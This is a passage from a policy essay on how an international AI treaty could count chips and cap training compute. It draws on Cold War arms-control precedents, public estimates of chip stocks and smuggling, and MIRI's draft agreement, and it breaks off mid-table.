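The count went wrong again when the Soviet Union broke up. Its successors had divided the Soviet allowance at Tashkent, but the reduction liabilities they declared in December 1992 fell short of the original Soviet ones by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles. In the Caucasus and Moldova, armed groups outside government control held some of the equipment, fighting had wrecked some, and departing Russian troops had left behind vehicles fit only for scrap. Nobody claimed ownership of this equipment, so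 dishonesty explains at most part of the shortfall. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for tanks lost in battle, which the treaty did not give. By November 1994 the shortfall in tanks had narrowed to 539, but the shortfall in armoured combat vehicles had grown to 1,394.

A chip agreement that counted chips by location would give its parties the same reason to move them before the count. Negotiators might guard against this by choosing a counting date before the negotiations began, so that later transfers wouldn't lower anyone's total. That would require reliable records from that date. Chipmakers' sales records might serve, though none of the four treaties offers a direct precedent for using them.

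### Weighting chips of different generations

Counting each chip as one would make it easy to meet a limit by scrapping old chips. CFE states could do something similar with old tanks, but the performance gap between generations of AI chips is wide and keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 per cent to roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

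Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the exact formula for H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips of each type × peak speed of that type ÷ peak speed of an H100, added up over all types

Peak speed here means how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. These are calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a short format that gives up some precision for speed. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. A TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s.

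Suppose a country has a million H100s and a million TPUv7s, and agrees to halve its stock. If the agreement counts chips, the country can scrap every H100 and keep 70 per cent of its computing power. If the agreement counts H100-equivalents, the country must cut from 3.3 million to 1.65 million, so even after scrapping every H100 it must also scrap about 280,000 TPUv7s.

The calculation resembles the way START attributed warheads to missiles, since both multiply the number of items of each type by a fixed value for that type. START's values measured what the parties cared about, the number of warheads a missile could deliver, but peak speed is a rougher guide to what a chip can do. During inference, chips also have to fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another, so a chip with fast arithmetic may spend much of its time waiting for data. Epoch has therefore developed a separate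 index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication.

The choice between the two measures makes a large difference. Epoch estimates that in one year the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average inference capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold. A country could replace old chips with new ones, keep its total H100-equivalents constant, and still run many more AI systems at once.

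China would also have reason to dispute the weights. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not match real performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and also warns against relying on operations per second alone. If Huawei's chips do less work than their ratings suggest, a treaty based on rated speed would overstate China's stock. China would then have to retire Nvidia chips, or more Huawei ones, to make up for computing power it never had. Negotiators could settle this by testing a sample of each chip type on agreed tasks and listing the resulting values in an annex, much as START's negotiators listed warheads by missile type.

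### Ways of locating chips

Inspectors could start with what the owners report and check it on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as the low-technology approach, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin straight away, provided they let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find, several sites can share one training run over a network, and only a few companies supply the chips.

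Those companies' records offer a second count that doesn't depend on the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a narrow supply chain in which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each finished chip uses a known amount of memory, packaging and silicon. In its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI uses those quantities to check its estimates of chip sales. An inspector could check a declared production figure the same way. If a company's suppliers have delivered enough memory for a million chips and it reports making 800,000, it would need to explain the difference.

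Production records show how many chips exist, but not where they are now. A registry would record each chip's owner and location and update the entry whenever the chip moved. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an appendix on finding existing chips, which no registry has tracked since they were made.

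A chip could also confirm its location by answering a timed message. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the question was sent must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. If someone extracts the key, however, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would first need better protection against tampering, and older ones would need an extra processor.

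Bills before both houses of the US Congress in 2025 would have required such checks in export-controlled chips, according to a Fudan University page on the trade in these chips. The United States would use the checks to keep American chips out of China. A treaty would need a version that China also trusted, and China would have good reason to distrust a tracking device designed by its rival.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all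 four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

That threshold is far too high for some proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, and satellites will not find clusters that small. Even large sites are harder to find when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

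### How far the public estimates agree

Researchers outside government have already made rough inventories, and they can account for far more chips by tracing sales than by looking for buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 large systems from public information and estimated that these made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in a later search, the facilities Epoch had located held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. By tracing sales, Epoch assigned 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to named companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to Chinese owners in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

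The sales method also involves a lot of estimation. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't publish a full list of who bought what. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among these customers, then checks the result against their investment spending. The method counts a chip when the chipmaker delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can be counted weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The method leaves out unsold chips in the chipmaker's warehouse, which a treaty would have to include for the same reason that the INF Treaty covered missiles in storage.

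The estimates of the American share are close. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch's import data, which come mainly from customs records, suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The closeness may be partly a coincidence, because American companies own many chips abroad, so the share under American control should be higher than the share on American soil.

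China's share is harder to measure. Epoch's import data put it at about 10 per cent, including chips made in China, while the 1.12 million chips in the ownership data are less than 6 per cent of the total. The two percentages may be consistent, because the ownership data leave out smuggled chips and a chip count doesn't adjust for speed. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its chart as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

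These sources are also less independent than they appear. The Federal Reserve's chart uses Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch, and ChinaTalk borrows Epoch's method. If Epoch has made a systematic mistake, the others may well have repeated it.

Smuggling causes the widest disagreement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are somewhat lower, but Epoch AI notes that their ranges overlap its own. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

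The median smuggling estimate implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.3 million arrived legally or came from Chinese factories. If the 1.3 million figure is right, the full range of smuggling estimates puts the total between 1.6 and 2.9 million, a range too wide for a treaty to base a percentage cut on.

However, an agreement would begin with declarations by the two governments, and governments can demand records that outside researchers never see. Public estimates would then serve as a check, and for the largest sites they may already be good enough. For instance, Epoch has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

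### What undeclared chips do to a cut

The effect of an incomplete inventory is easy to calculate. Let u be the undeclared share of the true stock and r the share by which a country cuts its declared stock. The declared part is 1 − u of the whole, and a fraction 1 − r of it survives the cut. The undeclared part survives completely:

share remaining = (1 − u)(1 − r) + u = (1 − r) + ur

The term 1 − r is the share of the stock that should remain under the treaty, and ur is the excess. If a country fails to declare 5 per cent of its chips and cuts the rest by 90 per cent, it keeps 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 per cent of its original stock. Adding the undeclared 5 per cent to the intended 10 gives 15 per cent, which is good enough for a quick estimate but slightly too high, because the 10 per cent is calculated from the whole stock instead of the declared 95 per cent.

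The excess is a small share of the original stock but a much larger share of what is left. A country that still has 14.5 per cent of its original stock has 45 per cent more chips than the treaty allows. A rival that started with the same number and cut honestly would now have fewer chips. The table shows the share of the original stock that remains for each of three undeclared shares.

| Undeclared share of the true stock | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
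|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 50.8% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| One third | 66.7% | 40% | 34% |

Deep cuts require a more accurate inventory than shallow ones. To keep the remaining stock within 10 per cent of the target, no more than 10 per cent of the original stock can be undeclared if the cut is a half, and only about 1.1 per cent if it is nine-tenths. Governments could therefore begin with a modest reduction while inspectors were still correcting the count.

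The 5 per cent in the example is about the share of the world's AI chips that public evidence leaves unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of what Epoch has not assigned to a company, which would leave on the order of a million of the 20.2 million chips untraced. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects governments to do better. In Plan A, the central scenario of its *AI 2040*, the United States and China find each other's existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that this search would find 98.5 per cent of the chips. The reasoning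 is that large data centres are hard to hide and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

Plan A doesn't call for a 90 per cent cut, but if a country cut its declared chips by that much while hiding 1.5 per cent of its total stock, it would keep 11.35 per cent of the total. That is 13.5 per cent more than the treaty intended, which a rival might accept. After a 99 per cent cut, the same hidden chips would leave the country with two and a half times its allowance. Alexander also reports the group's calculation that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to produce AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage. If that is correct, a small undeclared share matters much less than one would think from the percentages alone.

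The smuggling estimates make 98.5 per cent look optimistic for China today. Customer records identify only the first buyer, and a smuggled chip has usually passed through a reseller or shell company since. If China declared only the chips it had obtained legally, and Epoch's median is right, a third of its stock would be undeclared, and a 90 per cent cut in declared chips would leave 40 per cent of the total in place. Beijing might not be lying in such a declaration, because smuggled chips, like the abandoned vehicles in the Caucasus, belong to people with good reason not to claim them. Washington could improve the count by promising not to punish owners who came forward, but it would be forgiving breaches of its own export controls.

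### Chips as a counting unit

A treaty would first need to define which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis and leave to later research whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. The omission seems safe for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could enlist that many in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips.

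The speed of production is a bigger weakness. It took months or years to build a silo, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it would rise by about 70 per cent in seven months, the time between the INF inventory and that treaty's entry into force. An inventory that old would miss about two-fifths of the chips in use. Even the six months between data exchanges would be too long. A chip agreement would have to either stop production when it entered into force, as the INF Treaty did, or count each chip as it left the factory.

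It also isn't obvious which country a chip should count against. An American cloud company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent its chips to a Chinese developer. A rule based on location, like the CFE Treaty's, would count those chips as Malaysian and leave them outside a US-China agreement. A rule based on ownership would count them as American, and one based on use would count them as Chinese. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates for each, with import data for location and a list of owners for ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of the computing power that the largest developers use.

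Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the chips on which they train and run their models, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Counting chips by user instead of owner doesn't change the national total when both are American. It does when Chinese customers rent chips abroad, and Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out that capacity.

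Ownership is probably the best basis for a count, because a chip usually has one owner, who can produce a purchase record, while its users may change from hour to hour. The parties would then have to limit renting separately. Each could require its cloud companies to report foreign customers above a certain size, and the capacity those customers rented would also count towards their home country's total. Counting rented chips for both countries would overstate the world's stock, but it would stop either party from getting around its ceiling by renting chips in the other's data centres or a third country's.

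Inspectors would still need access to the data centres, and about 18 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's import data has ended up outside both the United States and China. The INF Treaty let inspectors into the countries that hosted the missiles, but those countries were allies of one side or the other and already had foreign troops on their soil. A government that has attracted American data centres with cheap land and electricity has made no such commitment, and it would have to agree before Chinese inspectors could count the chips.

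## Capping training compute and model size

A limit on training compute restricts what developers do with their chips, however many they own. Its closest precedent in arms control is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals but agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites that treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The test limit hindered the development of bigger warheads, and MIRI hopes that a limit on training runs would hinder the development of more capable models.

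The parallel with the treaties holds only while training compute is a good predictor of a model's capabilities, and compute predicts them less well every year as algorithms become more efficient.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The chip-based formula given earlier needs records from the data centre. A common rule of thumb reaches the same total from the model instead:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

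Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The chips perform about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors could check one method against the other. If a company's chip logs imply three times as much training compute as its model and data do, the company also used the chips for something else, and inspectors can ask what. Outsiders often have neither set of records, so public compute figures for the leading companies' models are mostly estimates.

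### Why regulators count compute instead of parameters

Parameter count looks like the simpler measure, since an inspector could read it off the file of model weights. It is a poor guide to capability because data matters too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. A developer can make up for fewer parameters with more data. In the example above, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need the same compute as the larger one. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count overstates the computing they do.

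A ceiling on parameters would push developers towards small models with long training runs. Small models are easier to copy and need fewer chips to run, and the parties would want the opposite. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in eight proposed agreements and list limits on total training compute, later training and the speed of chip clusters, but none on parameters.

Compute also has practical advantages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours it because it is a number that regulators can check, and because a developer must commit it before any dangerous ability appears. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold does not affect most of the industry. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

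### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places additional duties on the developers of such models. The presumption resembles START's attributed warheads, because a regulator can apply it without first establishing what the model can do. Unlike START, the Act doesn't count a country's models or limit their total, so a company can train as many models above the threshold as it likes if it fulfils the additional duties.

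*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this kind of threshold as a simple decision rule that subjects anyone above a certain value to more scrutiny. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. A dollar limit allows more compute as computing gets cheaper, so it is unsuitable for a drawdown.

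Some advocates of regulation want compute thresholds to rise over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments would raise the threshold of 10^26 FLOP so that it continued to cover only a few leading systems. That makes sense if the aim is to spare smaller companies paperwork, but an AI drawdown would have to lower the threshold.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), European regulators rely on the compute figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept unverified figures in a treaty. The existing thresholds also impose no duties based on the compute a developer uses for inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

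### MIRI's thresholds

Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI propose much lower limits and would ban what the EU only regulates. The figures in their November 2025 draft had not changed by May 2026.

| Threshold | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Developer reports it in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Banned above this level |
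| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned above this level |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Connected groups of chips | Owner must keep larger groups in declared, monitored facilities |

The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about three days. MIRI set this ceiling slightly below the compute used to train strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. Its researchers argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so the limit should err on the low side and leave a margin for better algorithms. Other proposals are much more permissive. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, four proposals name ceilings, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four leave the number open.

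By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft doesn't recall these models, but it limits further training to 10^23 FLOP to stop developers from improving them substantially. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to divide a large improvement into several runs of just under 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve these runs, because each would exceed 10^22 FLOP, but a final treaty would do better to apply the limit to their combined compute.

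The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. MIRI calculates that a small undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban applies. Owners would have 120 days from entry into force to move larger clusters into declared facilities, and governments would update their registers at least every 90 days.

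The draft also requires a developer to count both the operations it performed and their equivalent in 16-bit operations, and to report the higher number. This rule prevents developers from lowering their reported total by using shorter, faster number formats. The definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

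An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits and describes its numbers as guesses. It would have let a run go ahead if the international agency did not reply within 30 days. The November draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It does allow exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology, which may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

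The ceiling would take effect at once for new training, although MIRI also describes a gradual way of reaching the full agreement.

### A START-sized cut in training compute

Researchers measure the combined effect of hardware and methods as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training efficiency has tripled since a given date, a run of 10^24 FLOP now produces a model as good as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have produced then.

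START brought each side down from about 10,500 attributed warheads to 6,000 over seven years, a fall of about 43 per cent, or 8 per cent a year. Suppose an AI agreement lowered its ceiling on training compute at the same pace while efficiency tripled every year. After seven years the permitted effective compute would be

(6,000 ÷ 10,500) × 3^7 = 0.571 × 2,187 ≈ 1,250

times its starting value. On paper the parties would have cut training by almost half, yet a developer at the new ceiling could build a model that would have required 1,250 times the old ceiling with the old methods. The model would not be 1,250 times as capable, since each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in compute. It would still be far better than anything the original ceiling allowed.

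The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI's researchers, puts the rate at about sixfold. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, puts it at 16-fold or 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how he averages his results.

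| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate from | Effective compute after seven years of START-rate cuts | Yearly cut needed to keep effective compute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1,250 times the start | 67% |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 160,000 times | 83% |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 150 million times | 94% |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 trillion times | 98% |

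The largest figures in the table assume that a rate measured over about two years will last for seven. Gains of 60-fold a year probably won't last that long, so these figures are not forecasts. The last column is more useful because it depends on only one year's rate. Lowering the ceiling by 8 per cent a year is far too slow at any of the four rates.

### How reliable the efficiency estimates are

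The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Scher measures what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He separates this from frontier progress, which is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given level of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a treaty meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach.

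Scher takes a series of test scores, finds the models that reached each one with less training compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the requirement fell. The results range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. Readers of the longer version, also titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, objected that a method with such erratic results is unreliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, might be driving the results. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold.

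Critics also noted that newer developers may tune their models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. But one of them predicted that the compute needed for a particular score would fall roughly 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and Scher thought that quite likely. Both expected much more than a threefold gain, so they disagreed mainly about the method. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

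Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates and finds faults in all of them. Some rely on statistical models that wrongly assume every company has equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, Parker Whitfill, correcting this could reduce the growth rate in one of the estimates to as little as a ninth of its original value. There is also too little public data to properly measure progress in post-training, the further training that follows the initial phase. The newsletter's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

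*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three lower estimates, between about threefold and fourfold, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The conclusion about a START-like timetable holds whichever of these numbers is right. Even at twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's and Scher's intervals, effective compute would rise 73-fold over seven years. The choice of number matters a great deal for a timetable designed to keep up, because a yearly cut of 94 per cent would be a very different obligation from one of 67 per cent.

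### Better models from smaller runs

A treaty could not correct for efficiency gains by assuming a single rate of improvement, because individual models vary too much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. It also estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which performed similarly and came out about a month earlier. These are outside estimates, but if they are even roughly right, a regulator who ranked these models by training compute would have misjudged their relative capabilities.

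Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. A ceiling that counts all training, as MIRI's does, would include reinforcement learning, but the equivalent gain in compute can be much larger than the compute that reinforcement learning adds to the total.

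Reasoning models also rely heavily on inference, which a ceiling on training does not limit. *Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get leading capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model that someone has already trained, or spend more compute on inference, which is the only one of the four that needs no additional training.

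Distillation causes a different counting problem. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model, which understates the total because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

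Negotiators could count a larger model's training compute toward any smaller model that learned from it. START's rule for new missile types was similar, counting what a missile could carry as well as what its owner had tested. The compute rule would be harder to apply, because inspectors can infer a missile's throw-weight from its flight but can't reliably tell which model wrote a piece of text. It might also be too strict, because a model that learned only a little from one large predecessor would still count as large.

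A ceiling that ended the training of large models would also end the supply of new ones to distil. Developers could still distil existing models, so the gains from distillation would probably shrink over time rather than stop at once. The ceiling would limit these gains most if the treaty came into force before the most capable models existed.

### Ceilings that fall over time

One response is to lower the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise it using broad tests of capability. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would lower the limit. They point out that the European Commission can similarly change the AI Act's threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

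MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical agency change the limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. If Chinese companies had just found a more efficient method, China would have a reason to block a cut that the United States wanted, and the reverse could happen just as easily.

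An automatic formula would avoid the veto, but the parties would have to set its rate in advance. If they assumed that efficiency triples each year and it actually rose sixfold, the permitted effective compute would double every year and reach 128 times its starting value after seven years. If they assumed a 16-fold rise and the actual rise was threefold, the permitted effective compute would fall by a factor of more than five each year, including for harmless uses. Testing models as the panel proposes would reduce this error, but the tests can detect a more efficient method only after someone has used it.

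Even a formula with the right rate could keep lowering the limits for only a few years. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over four years if it fell threefold each year, or in about two and a half if it fell sixfold. At 10^22 FLOP, the ban would cover runs that 16 H100s can complete in a week, so the parties would also have to lower the 16-chip limit. Cutting that limit threefold each year would bring it below a single H100 after two and a half years.

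Barnett (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The Closing Window*, which analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He argues that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also co-wrote the draft agreement, so his paper is not an independent check on it, but he describes how the scheme could fail despite having every reason to want it to work.

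Barnett also considers distributed training, in which someone could combine many small clusters over a network while keeping each below the limit. Governments could restrict the memory of undeclared clusters, and MIRI's draft already does so. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though Barnett thinks a competent adversary might hide it.

### Restrictions on research

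MIRI proposes to address the shrinking ceiling by slowing the improvement in methods. Its draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the training code would be a sign of forbidden research.

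None of the four arms treaties went this far. START let each side design new missiles and adjusted the count to account for them. MIRI thinks AI needs stricter limits because a single idea can matter so much. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year, and the next such advance might come with little warning.

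The parties would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. A government could plausibly monitor that many people. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on a new approach would need little equipment.

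Barnett describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state could run a secret programme, and even an innocent state might be unable to prove it had none without opening classified sites. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less. He still thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

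Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of the recent progress in AI, perhaps most, comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Companies now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialist firms large sums for more. This reliance on data makes the restrictions harder to draw. MIRI's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data, but a hospital that cleans its records to train a diagnostic tool does much the same work. An inspector would have to judge whether the hospital's techniques would also improve a general model.

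### Whether less compute slows progress

The calculated 1,250-fold rise assumes that efficiency would keep improving at its old rate while training runs shrank. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, which is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers have increased their compute about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may be the growing benefit of a few old ones.

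According to the paper, two such changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind should stop too.

The effect could be large enough to make a START-like timetable workable. Epoch AI converts the paper's results into a gain of 2.23-fold a year for runs of around 10^23 FLOP. If 88 per cent of that gain depended on growing scale, the remaining 12 per cent would add only about 10 per cent a year (2.23^0.12 ≈ 1.10). With the ceiling falling by 8 per cent a year, effective compute would then be only about 12 per cent higher after seven years, whereas a threefold annual gain would make it 1,250 times higher.

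The evidence for this favourable result is limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. They left out post-training and took their figure for better data from earlier work. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely explanation. If so, progress would continue under a compute cap, though perhaps more slowly.

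Scarce compute could also slow the search for new methods. Many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, as one of the researchers behind GPT-4.5 has remarked, so companies need large trial runs to find out which to keep. A ceiling on each run would prevent the largest trials. However, developers under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would only need methods that work at 10^24, and they could lawfully test those at full scale if inspectors approved. They would also still have all the chips they had used for bigger runs. Ten thousand H100s could complete more than 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a ceiling without a cut in chips might lead companies to use their spare capacity to find methods that get more capability from the same compute, which would make the ceiling less effective.

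## Counting deployed AI capability

A limit on training new models would leave every existing model in service. To reduce the AI already in use, the parties would need a unit to count, as arms negotiators counted launchers and tanks. They could choose from at least six.

The simplest is the number of models released, meaning those that a developer offers to customers. The parties could instead count the copies running, where a copy is one set of model weights loaded onto chips and ready for work. They could also measure inference compute, in FLOP. The rule of thumb for training compute applies here with a factor of 2 instead of 6, because a finished model reads and writes tokens without adjusting its parameters:

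inference FLOP ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The remaining units measure results instead of machinery: the number of users, the number of tasks the models perform, and their test scores.

### One model replaces another

Suppose a lab serves 10 million users with a model of 100 billion parameters. It runs 1,000 copies of the model, each on eight chips, and the copies together perform 40 million tasks a day at 10,000 tokens per task. The lab then replaces this model with one of 25 billion parameters that does the same tasks equally well, at the same speed, on two chips per copy.

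| Unit | Large model | Small model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
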